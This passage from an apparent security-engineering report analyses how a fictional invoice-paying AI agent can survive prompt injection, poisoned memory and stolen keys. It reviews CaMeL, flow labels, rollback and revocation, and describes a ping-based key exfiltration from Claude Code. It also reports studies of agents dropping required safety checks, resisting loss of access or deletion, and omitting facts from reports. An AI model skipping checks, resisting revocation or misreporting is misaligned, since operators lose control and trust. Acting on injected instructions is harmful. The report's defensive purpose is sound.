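The softspots fall from six to four, leaving {E, M, Y, T}. The contracts and the supplier records, which hold the company's essential asset, are no longer softspots. The manual route also becomes safer, because a clerk who copies an account number from V during an attack will now copy the right one. I1 now costs the company one payment instead of every later payment to that supplier.

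The company cannot withdraw the permission to release payments, and narrowing it by type of action does not help, because the theft and the legitimate task are both payments. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on delegated permissions, classes 14 cases (78%) as "intent overlap", meaning that the attack uses the same type of action as the user's task. Telling a legitimate payment from a theft requires checking the account number and where that number came from.

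### Putting the protection outside the model

The contract repository and the supplier records must themselves reject the agent's changes, because if the agent is only instructed not to make them, the decision stays with the model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concludes that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security rules in the system around it.

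In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a computer user and the software around it to an operating system, which has to protect its files even when a user falls for a phishing email. They tested four open-source agents against this standard: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. They tried 16 attacks, using either messages to the agent or malicious add-ons, and allowed three attempts at each. A separate monitor watched for effects such as changed files and network connections, so the results did not depend on what the agent reported.

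| Agent | Successful attacks | Attacks that applied to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 16 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 12 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 15 |

The two attacks that worked on all four agents were extracting another user's data and sending messages to outsiders. All four also put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, which is why an injection can affect so much.

Limits outside the model worked better. Five of the attacks targeted protected code, settings and passwords. The three agents that ran with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch, blocked 13 of 15 attempts. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, blocked none.

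These results come from an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When Pirch and colleagues switched to GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw but only from seven to six on IronClaw, though they had not adapted the attacks to the new model. They emphasise the attacks that worked whatever the model, but the OpenClaw figures also show that a stronger model can prevent many attacks on a poorly protected agent. Even with GPT-5.5, an attacker could still read another user's data on OpenClaw.

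### CaMeL and the source of each value

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, can check where an account number came from. It uses two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and keeps the one that plans away from outside text. Applied to the procurement agent, it would work like this:

1. A clerk asks the agent to pay the day's invoices. The planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but no invoices. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, looks up the contract and the account number, compares the terms and pays.
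2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program, runs it step by step. When it needs the supplier's name or the amount from an invoice, it passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, describes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The company could require that any account number sent to the payment tool come from V.

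The fraudster's line in I1 never reaches the planning model, so it cannot add a step to the program. The policy would also reject an account number from an invoice, the scheduler or the memory. At worst, a stranger could trigger a payment to a supplier already on file, so mainly dishonest suppliers could profit. The company still has to withdraw the agent's permission to change supplier records, because a number from V is only as reliable as the people and programs that can write to V. Neither measure affects I4.

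The separation is incomplete. The program may contain a line such as "if the supplier has delivered, pay", and a false invoice could make the quarantined model wrongly answer yes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Outside text can determine which of the planner's steps run but cannot add new ones. They also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influences, for example when an untrusted value determines whether the program changes a trusted one.

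### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no policies, so the drop came only from separating planning from reading. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to finalize its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the plan already provides for it.

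Rules about where data may go can reduce task completion more than permission limits do. *SPA* (2026), a related design for agents that keep information between requests, reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with hidden instructions. In its most capable configuration, adding the rules cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and successful attacks from 0.4% to 0.0%. The permission limits in *Bounded Agents* reduced task completion by 8.6 points in interactive use.

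CaMeL's security benefit depends on the model a company uses. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. A company with a recent model might therefore give up 13 tasks in 100 to stop one or two hijackings in 100 attempts. This comparison understates the benefit, because real attackers adapt and a stolen payment can cost far more than an unfinished task.

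Whether the extra failures are acceptable depends partly on the mission. If the procurement agent failed on an extra 13.4% of its 60 daily invoices, staff would have to pay about eight more by hand. With the 24-point loss in *SPA*, they would have to pay about 14 more. They can handle 40, so the essential service would continue in both cases. Invoices also follow similar steps each time, so the planner should run into fewer unexpected situations than in maintenance work.

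This calculation assumes that a failed task stops visibly. In several of the maintenance tests, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the program continued. Similarly, an invoice agent could check an invoice against last year's contract and pay the wrong amount.

### Harmless permissions that do harm together

The table of permissions lists each permission separately, so it doesn't show the risks of combining them. For example, an agent that can read contracts and send mail can send one supplier's prices to a competitor. The permission to send mail looks harmless in the table because none of the five scenarios uses it.

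*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu et al., 2026) looked for such combinations among skills, which are ready-made add-ons for agents. It took 13,598 skills that a marketplace had checked and labelled clean, and worked out which outputs an agent could pass to which inputs. It found 612 dangerous chains, and its attacks on them succeeded 79.2% of the time across three agent programs and three models. A second scanner, from Cisco, rated every skill safe in 84 of the chains and flagged at least one skill in 522 others, so checking skills individually often gives some warning but does not reveal the chain.

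In one demonstration, an agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it. The user asked the agent to check the inbox and handle whatever was needed. A phishing email in the inbox asked for the messages about an audit, and the agent sent the attacker contract amounts and vendor names. The attacker had the advantage of knowing which skills the user had installed, and named the sending skill in the email.

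The procurement agent has 12 such pairs that could leak data. Four permissions let it read private information: mail, contracts, supplier records and memory. Three let it send text outside the company: sending mail, booking a delivery slot and releasing a payment, which carries a reference line. Withdrawing the two write permissions removes none of these pairs.

People can easily overlook a route by which data can leave the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. The paper reviews 11 real attacks and finds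 a failure to control the flow of information in all of them, but excessive permissions in only about half.

### How far flow rules help

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that once an agent has read confidential material, it loses permission to send anything outside for the rest of the session. The procurement agent reads a contract for every invoice, so it could no longer email suppliers after the first one. The company could start a new session for each task, but the agent still couldn't answer a supplier's question about that supplier's prices. CaMeL's tags allow a more precise rule. If each contract's tag lists the company and the supplier that signed it as permitted readers, the agent can quote the contract to that supplier but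 not to a competitor.

Labels tend to spread, however. When an agent combines information with two different labels, the cautious choice is to give the result the stricter one:

*new label = current label ⊔ incoming label*

where ⊔ picks the stricter of the two. After reading one contract, the agent would have to treat everything it writes as confidential, even a note about the warehouse's opening hours. Labels for untrusted data spread in the same way. A rule that no untrusted value may reach the payment tool would stop every payment, since the amount always comes from an outside invoice. The company would need an exception, for example for amounts that do not exceed the contract price.

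Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" to see how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. They gave tasks of up to 20 tool calls to groups of five to 20 agents and counted the calls that involved sensitive data. Fewer calls involved sensitive data when more agents shared the work, and fewer still when the sensitive tools belonged to particular agents. But adding agents also added connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have ten connections and 20 have 190. Even the best arrangement left some label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels, known as declassification. The simulation used no language models, and it measured the spread of labels rather than the number of tasks completed.

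The company might therefore split the procurement agent into one agent that pays invoices and another that writes to suppliers. This creates a new weak point where one agent instructs the other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as data, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

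Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter blocks tool output from entering the instructions. No attack in their tests succeeded against it. It lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

All of these rules depend on correct labels, which take a lot of work to produce by hand and are unreliable when software infers them, according to Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. In their example, which involves no attacker, an agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and emails a colleague the reason. Their rules, derived from a hazard analysis, would block that email only if the appointment is labelled "private".

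Some sensitive information has no label because it emerges only when someone combines several facts. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can infer such information from several sources, even when it is allowed to read each one. The procurement agent might tell a supplier that payments will now take longer, that the company has cancelled two deliveries and that it won't renew a contract this month. The supplier could reasonably guess that the company is short of cash, even if the agent was allowed to share each of those facts.

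## Resistance, recognition and recovery in agent deployments

Withdrawing two permissions leaves the procurement agent with four softspots: its email, the model, the payment tool and the credential service. The agent needs all four to pay an invoice, so the company has to protect them rather than remove them. To finish step 4, the analysts fill in a Survivability Map. Its "current" rows describe the company before the analysis and, like the rest of the example, are fictional.

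| Scenario | | Resistance | Recognition | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1, false invoice | Current | The agent's instructions say to take account numbers from V | None until the supplier asks for its money | Correct V by hand; ask the bank to recall the payment |
| | Recommended | Stop the agent editing V; make the payment tool look up the number itself | Compare each day's payments with a clerks' copy of V | Restore that supplier's record; pay the real supplier by hand |
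| I2, compromised scheduler | Current | A check when the company first connected the scheduler | A buyer may notice the altered contract | Ask the supplier for its copy of the contract |
| | Recommended | Stop the agent editing contracts; same payment tool | Same daily comparison | Disconnect the scheduler and book deliveries by phone |
| I3, false memory | Current | None | None; the log goes back only 30 days | Correct V, which leaves the note in K |
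| | Recommended | Record where each note came from; same payment tool | Same daily comparison; keep the log for a year | Erase K first, then check V |
| I4, stolen token | Current | A bank key that never expires | The monthly bank statement | Ask the bank to cancel the key |
| | Recommended | Keys that expire in minutes and cover one payment | Same daily comparison | Revoke the key and any made from it; check payments in progress |
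| I5, overwritten contracts | Current | None once the agent decides to overwrite | Suppliers complain | Rebuild the terms from suppliers' copies |
| | Recommended | Have a buyer approve each renewal | Alert staff when the agent refuses unusually many invoices | Restore the earlier versions; pay the refused invoices by hand |

### Narrower and shorter-lived authority

At present the model gives the payment tool an account number, and the tool pays that account. The company could change the tool so that the model supplies only a supplier's ID and an amount, and ordinary code looks up the account number in V. Once the agent can no longer edit V, this change gives the same protection in I1, I2 and I3 as CaMeL's policy on account numbers, and it takes much less work because it covers only one value.

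It does nothing about I4, because a thief with the bank key can go straight to the bank. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when the job is complete. If a thief copies a ten-minute key at a random moment, it works for another five minutes on average, whereas the company's current key would work until somebody read the monthly statement. A key can also be scoped to permit only certain actions, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated account. Neither limit helps much if the thief can still request new keys from the credential service.

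The agencies also want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would be serious, and want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes that can guide this decision: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. Reading a contract has no effect, and booking a delivery slot is compensable if the agent can cancel it for a known fee. Sending an email is irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. A payment is harder to classify because the recipient could be an honest supplier, who would refund a duplicate, or a thief, who would not.

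If the company treated every payment as irreversible, a clerk would have to review 60 payments a day and would probably start approving them without checking. The company could instead require approval only for large payments, first payments to a supplier and payments soon after a change of bank details. The clerk should see the invoice and the contract as well as the agent's summary, because Truong-Le and colleagues note that an agent can undermine approval by giving a misleading reason or by splitting a harmful action into several steps that look harmless.

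Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden of approvals by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counting where different rules would have paused it. A rule requiring approval before every change would have paused 1,209 harmless runs a total of 1,895 times, and would have caught the harmful action in 18 of the 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a single action. A second rule also required approval before the agent sent anything out after reading data. It would have caught all 29 with only nine more pauses, but the whole gain came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

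### When a check stops working

When an approval or scanning service fails, an agent trying to finish a task may carry on without it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Detour Is the Danger* by deliberately making protective services fail. In one workflow, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. The researchers made the scanner fail and checked whether the agent uploaded the report anyway, judging by files, uploads and database queries rather than the agent's own account.

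The main experiment on how agents respond to failures tested four models on 12 workflows under nine conditions, which varied how often the service failed, how it reported the failure and whether the agent could obtain signed evidence of what had happened. Across 1,296 runs, agents dropped a required protection after a failure 314 times. In 284 of those cases they still completed the task, so a manager who checked only the finished work would have missed the problem.

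Clearer error messages did not help consistently. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even after a valid signed result showed that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro drop the protection much more often, in 20 of 36 runs when the service could fail three times compared with seven of 36 after one failure. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern.

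Agents also skipped a required protection when no service had failed, in 84 of 251 such runs in a separate experiment with seven models. The models included GPT-4o mini, from 2024, and none of the strongest models now available, so a current agent may do this less often. A company does not have to depend on this rate if the payment tool itself refuses any payment that lacks a successful check.

Ma and colleagues tested enforcement of this kind in 864 further runs. They counted 97 losses of protection in the 288 runs without enforcement and none in the 576 runs with it. A working gate should produce that result, so the effect on completed tasks is more informative. When the protective service failed and the gate only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed nine of 35 tasks. When the gate also returned an explanation of what was missing and how to proceed safely, the model completed 21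 of 33. Of the other three models, two gained less and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve.

A payment tool that refuses unchecked payments gives attackers a new target. Ma and colleagues describe how someone who shares a scanning service's quota could use it up and block everyone else from scanning. An attacker could similarly stop the procurement agent by overloading its approval service. The company loses little if staff can take over within the two-day margin, which is another reason to keep a manual route ready.

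### A misused agent looks normal

In I1, the log records that the agent read an email, updated a supplier's record, looked up an account number and released a payment. The company permits each of these steps, the credentials are valid, and the agent may take the same steps in legitimate work. The log would reveal the theft only if it also recorded that the update came from a line in a stranger's invoice and somebody read that entry. The six agencies warn that because detection tools learn normal behaviour, they may miss someone operating under a trusted agent's identity until other evidence confirms that something is wrong.

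Software that searches for unusual behaviour also has to cope with how rare theft is. At 60 invoices a day, the company makes about 15,000 payments in a year of 250 working days. Suppose a detector catches every theft but also flags 1% of honest payments. If there are three thefts a year,

*share of alarms that are real = 3 / (3 + 150) ≈ 2%*

where 150 is 1% of 15,000. Staff who find nothing behind 49 alarms out of 50 will soon stop looking carefully.

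The daily comparison in the Map raises fewer false alarms because it looks only for payments to unlisted accounts. Each evening, ordinary software checks every account number in the bank's list of payments against a copy of the supplier records that only clerks can change. In I1 to I4 the money goes to an account that isn't in that copy, so this one check reveals all four thefts within a day, much as one checksum helped against several of Sentinel's intrusions. It would miss I5, in which no money goes astray, and overcharging by a genuine supplier.

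The company still needs a log to find out how the money was lost. The agencies advise isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. To prevent this, each tool, including the payment tool, can send its own log entries to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes to existing ones.

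Those entries should record both the tool's name and the values the agent submitted. In the SURVAIVAL tests, Zhang and colleagues found that in 13% of the cases where agents resisted a decision about themselves, they called the expected tool but altered what they sent, for example by leaving important facts out of a report. A log of only the tool names would have looked normal in those cases.

### Taking authority back

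After I4, the company's first step is to have the bank cancel the key. This blocks new payments but not necessarily those already in progress. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel requests it has already submitted, and that preventing their effects requires coordination with the service that carries them out. Someone therefore has to ask the bank which payments it has accepted but not yet sent.

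The key may also have produced others. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes how one token can create a second token or start a queued job that no longer checks the first. Whether cancelling the original also stops these depends on the software. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, does not require a lasting link between a token and one exchanged for it. Vault, a product that stores and issues keys, normally revokes a token's "children" along with it but also allows "orphan" tokens that have no parent. A company should find out before an attack what cancelling a key will stop.

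An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. Ma and colleagues ran 112 scripted operations in which an agent's authority was revoked, changed in some other way or could no longer be confirmed after a safe plan was in place. A system that relied on the earlier authorisation rejected none of the operations, while a version that checked again at the moment of each action rejected all 112. The scripts ran on one local machine, so the test did not measure how quickly a revocation would reach a bank.

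All of these steps take place outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that telling the agent to give up its access, though easier, is unreliable. They used 142 scenarios to test whether agents resist decisions about themselves. They call this resistance "self-preservation" but make no claim about what the agent intends.

Agents showed self-preservation in 26% of all runs, but in 69% of runs where they had to decide whether to give up access or computing power. That was the highest rate among the nine kinds of decision tested, well above the rate for accepting shutdown, and all 15 models showed self-preservation at least some of the time. The 69% includes agents that protested and then complied, so it isn't a refusal rate. But across all kinds of decision, the person never got the outcome they needed in 70% of the cases of self-preservation.

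Self-preservation prevented the step in 82% of cases when the agent had to take it itself, but in fewer than half when the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered. Agents also blocked the outcome less often when the stakes were lower, in 12% of runs when they faced a restricted mode compared with 24% when they faced permanent deletion. A company can use both findings by letting an agent's keys expire unless a person renews them, and by suspending an agent before deciding whether to delete it.

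Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of decision with only two scenarios each. Some of the behaviour they count as delay might be welcome in practice, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 often handing the decision back to the human. Telling agents that they were in a test changed the results little. For a company that wants to revoke access, the exact rate matters less than how widely models differ, because an agent's supplier may replace the model without the company noticing.

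### What rolling back restores

The agencies recommend rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier working state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's state into the information it has gathered and the changes it has made to the world. Software can always roll back the information by deleting the later part of the agent's text. Whether it can reverse the changes depends on what the agent did.

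Rolling back an agent without also reversing its external actions can cause it to repeat them. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and crashes before recording the payment. The software restores the last saved state, in which the invoice is approved but unpaid, and the agent pays it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this kind of double payment under a single approval. *ACRFence* (2026) reports a test of a coding agent's built-in restore function in which all ten restored runs repeated an action that had already taken effect, compared with none of ten runs without a restore.

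The usual remedy is to give each payment a reference and reject any later payment that reuses it. But the restored agent in *ACRFence*'s payment example generated a fresh reference, so the second payment looked new. The procurement agent's payment tool should therefore build the reference itself, for instance from the supplier's ID and the invoice number. The tool should also check with the bank after a timeout, because *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that an error message does not prove that nothing happened.

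Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the person or program undoing the change must have authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. After I1, the company can meet the first two conditions by keeping old versions of V, but it fails the third as soon as the bank has used the false account number.

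They applied their five classes to 536 agent tools and labelled 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that change anything. These are draft labels that AI helped to write. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft did, so the true share of irreversible tools may be higher.

They also tested what happens when people keep working after an agent's mistake. An agent edited a file, a colleague edited it later, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's work in the four cases where the two had edited different paragraphs. Where both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The eight cases are variants of two situations, so they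 show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Similarly, the Map recommends restoring one supplier's record because restoring the whole of V would also erase a week of genuine changes.

When nobody can restore the old state, a company can try to compensate for the change, for example by asking for a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes including compensation in the original permission, so that a rule allowing a payment also authorises the action that reverses it. Compensation is still a separate operation that can fail, and it often depends on someone else. If an agent emails the wrong supplier, no compensating action is available and the company can only apologise.

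The same problem occurs in real cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents between people and AI systems, found no effective repair in 42 of 695 cases. In 20 of the 42, an agent had done something that people could not easily reverse. While exploring a booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it said it could not restore the person's place.

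Researchers have only recently begun to measure recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *UndoBench* (2026) tests whether an agent that can complete a task normally can also recover when a fault occurs before, during or just after a change to an outside system. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) introduces 50 scenarios in which harm has already occurred and the agent has to limit it, for example by recovering files or stopping a malicious program.

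### Cleaning the memory

I3 creates a different difficulty, because the backups may contain the attack. The false note enters K on day 0 and the theft happens on day 42. If the company keeps 30 daily backups of the memory, the oldest one dates from day 12 and already includes the note. A clean copy exists only if

*days of backups kept > days from planting to theft + days until someone notices*

which here means at least 44 days of backups, if the daily comparison reveals the theft one day later.

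Instructions planted in an agent's memory do not fade by themselves. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in material that a personal assistant would read, then started five fresh sessions to see whether the assistant acted on anything it had stored. With GPT-5.4, the instruction reached long-term memory in 8% of the relevant attacks, and the agent acted on it in all five later sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached memory in 22% of the attacks, and the agent acted on it in 17% to 22% of them in each session. Five sessions is a short period, but the stored file did not change between them, so there was no reason for the effect to weaken.

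Xu and colleagues told three models at the start of each session that they could inspect and edit their memory and challenge suspicious entries. None of the models removed or corrected any. Marking the stored text as untrusted reduced the number of instructions that got into memory, but it rarely changed what agents did with those already there. Newer models may do better, but the company can clean the memory without the agent's help.

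If every note carries its date and source, staff can delete everything that came from a particular email or tool. For the procurement agent, they can erase all of K. Step 2 showed that the agent can pay invoices with an empty memory, so the company would lose some convenience but no essential service. Staff have to erase K before correcting V, so that the note cannot undo the correction.

The company should also erase the agent's memory directly instead of asking the agent to do it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a coding agent that was asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of runs. The rate rose to 54% when the memory contained a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Resisting may protect the clinic in that case, but a company cleaning up after an attack cannot let the agent decide which notes to keep.

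### Paying invoices while the agent is off

Several of these recovery steps require the company to switch the agent off while invoices keep arriving. If staff can pay 40 of each day's 60 invoices by hand, the company has six working days before a payment is late. A short conventional program could pay some of the rest. It would read invoices in a standard format, check that the price and quantity match the contract exactly, take the account number from V and pay, leaving anything unusual for a clerk. Because the program has no language model, it cannot follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

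If the program pays *r* invoices a day, the earlier formula becomes

*working days until the first late payment = a × d / (a − h − r)*

where, as before, *a* is the day's invoices, *d* the margin in days and *h* the invoices that staff pay by hand. With *r* = 10, the company has 12 working days instead of six. With *r* = 20, the backlog never grows and the agent can stay off indefinitely.

This resembles the small program that the SEI's analysts proposed for keeping treatment plans available while Sentinel was down. It needs its own bank key so that revoking the agent's key doesn't stop it too. It also depends on V and C, so staff must check those records before starting it. If it works well, the company might reasonably question whether it needs the agent for those 20 invoices.

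### How well researchers have tested the safeguards

Most published safeguards aim to keep attackers out. In their review, Truong-Le and colleagues identified 452 distinct safeguards and sorted them into five types:

| Type | What it does | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Blocks hostile content or unsafe tools, for example by checking inputs | 247 |
| Detective | Identifies suspicious content or behaviour | 141 |
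| Containment | Limits the damage of a successful attack, for example through narrow permissions | 48 |
| Corrective | Removes or repairs what the attack has altered, such as a poisoned memory | 14 |
| Recovery | Supports the response after an incident, for example through revocation and notification | 2 |

The SEI's "recovery" covers the last two types, which together account for 16 safeguards, or 3.5%. The boundaries between types are not firm, since the review mentions audit logs under both detection and recovery, and its two coders initially agreed on the type of only 69% of the safeguards that both had recorded. The review also excluded ordinary model errors and, because of its July 2026 cutoff, missed the undo studies from that autumn. Recovery would still be a small share even if the true number of recovery safeguards were several times higher.

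The review also matches safeguards to the attacks they are meant to stop, giving 660 pairs, of which researchers had directly tested 278. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as strong in 32 pairs, meaning the safeguard dealt with the core of the attack and left it little chance of success under the conditions tested. They rated it as partial in 107, where the safeguard meaningfully reduced the attack's chance of success but left important gaps, and as limited in 139, where it was weak, indirect or easily broken. The other 382 pairs are untested, and some of those safeguards may work well.

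A company filling in a Survivability Map should therefore be careful about what it lists under "recommended". For example, researchers tested two defences against a poisoned document collection, a filter and a step that rephrases the query, and both gave only limited protection. Some of the procurement agent's measures need less evidence of this kind. If the bank stops accepting a key after ten minutes, a thief cannot use it after that, however clever the attack was.

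### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners comes closest to this Map of any official advice. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps working in part when some functions fail, and ways to return it to a version that behaved well. They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromise. They conclude that organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

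None of this advice includes identifying an organisation's essential services. The agencies say that an agent should keep some of its functions, but not how to decide which ones. Classifying actions by impact isn't enough to decide, because it ranks actions by the harm they could do, not by the harm that would follow if a service stopped. By that measure, releasing a payment is the procurement agent's most dangerous action and would be the first to suspend, even though Step 2 identified it as the one service that has to continue.

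The agencies may see little need for such a step, since a company that followed their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would not let one run an essential service. But they observe at the start of the same document that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. An organisation that uses agents this way could follow every recommendation on resilience and still end up with an agent that books delivery slots during an attack while suppliers go unpaid.

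## When the architecture is not fixed

The Survivability Map for the procurement agent depends on a diagram of ten components and a trace of one invoice through them. Sentinel's analysts could trace a request in their heads because ordinary code routed it the same way every time. A provider's request to view a plan, for example, always reached the reporting engine. An agent chooses each step while it works, and the steps available to it may change from week to week, so the next invoice may take a different route from the one traced.

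### Identical requests, different paths

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt 19 office tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, so any difference between runs came from the model. Ten runs of one task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences scored 0.87 and the inputs passed to the tools scored 0.69. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered these scores to 0.79 and 0.52.

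Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and Yagubyan left their randomness at the usual setting. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and turned the randomness off wherever a model allowed it. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as

*(2p − 1)²*

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a task.

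Runs can differ even with the randomness turned off, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the provider is handling. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that a tool may also return a slightly different result, which changes everything after it. They trained several Qwen models to behave more consistently and cut the variation in a performance score by up to 50.5% on one benchmark.

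Some of this variation does no harm to the method. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The set of essential components doesn't depend on order, so it is the same whether the agent looks up the account number before or after it opens the contract. Order does matter if the agent sometimes pays before checking the contract.

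Varying inputs are more worrying, because one of the procurement agent's inputs is an account number, and a wrong one can send money to a thief. Yagubyan calls variation in inputs benign because it did not predict whether a model completed its task, but in those tasks the differences were mostly in capitalization or the wording of a search.

### Tools that change after the analysis

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which programs called servers each offer one or more tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the version histories of 515 servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. In weekly checks of servers that run on someone else's machines, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over 12 weeks.

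Liu and colleagues then simulated such updates on 123 servers and gave 12 models the same tasks before and after. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. The damage came from adding or modifying tools, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. A company may therefore disrupt its invoice payments by giving the agent an unrelated new tool. Cosmetic changes seem to matter less, since most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested still performed well with renamed fields and new date formats.

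Other evidence suggests a slower pace. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, during which it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed at all. A small group accounted for most of the updates. Even so, if an agent used five servers picked at random from the registry, the chance that at least one entry would change within 30 days is

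*1 − (1 − 0.119)⁵ ≈ 47%*

Bharti tracked the published entries, not the tools themselves, which can change while their entries stay the same. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent identical calls to a recommendation tool from Amazon Web Services over 77 days. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers differed from the original answers by 0.10 after one day and by 1.00 after 55 days, although the recorded version never changed. The new recommendations may be legitimate, but an analyst who relied on the version number would have assumed that nothing had changed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, notes that the software connecting agents to tools does not alert users even when a tool's definition changes, which makes tools that become malicious after a customer's review harder to detect.

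Agents can also add components themselves. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task and that tools may load new software packages as they run. If the procurement agent started a second agent to chase a missing delivery note, the second agent would not appear on any architecture diagram.

### Changing memory and replaced models

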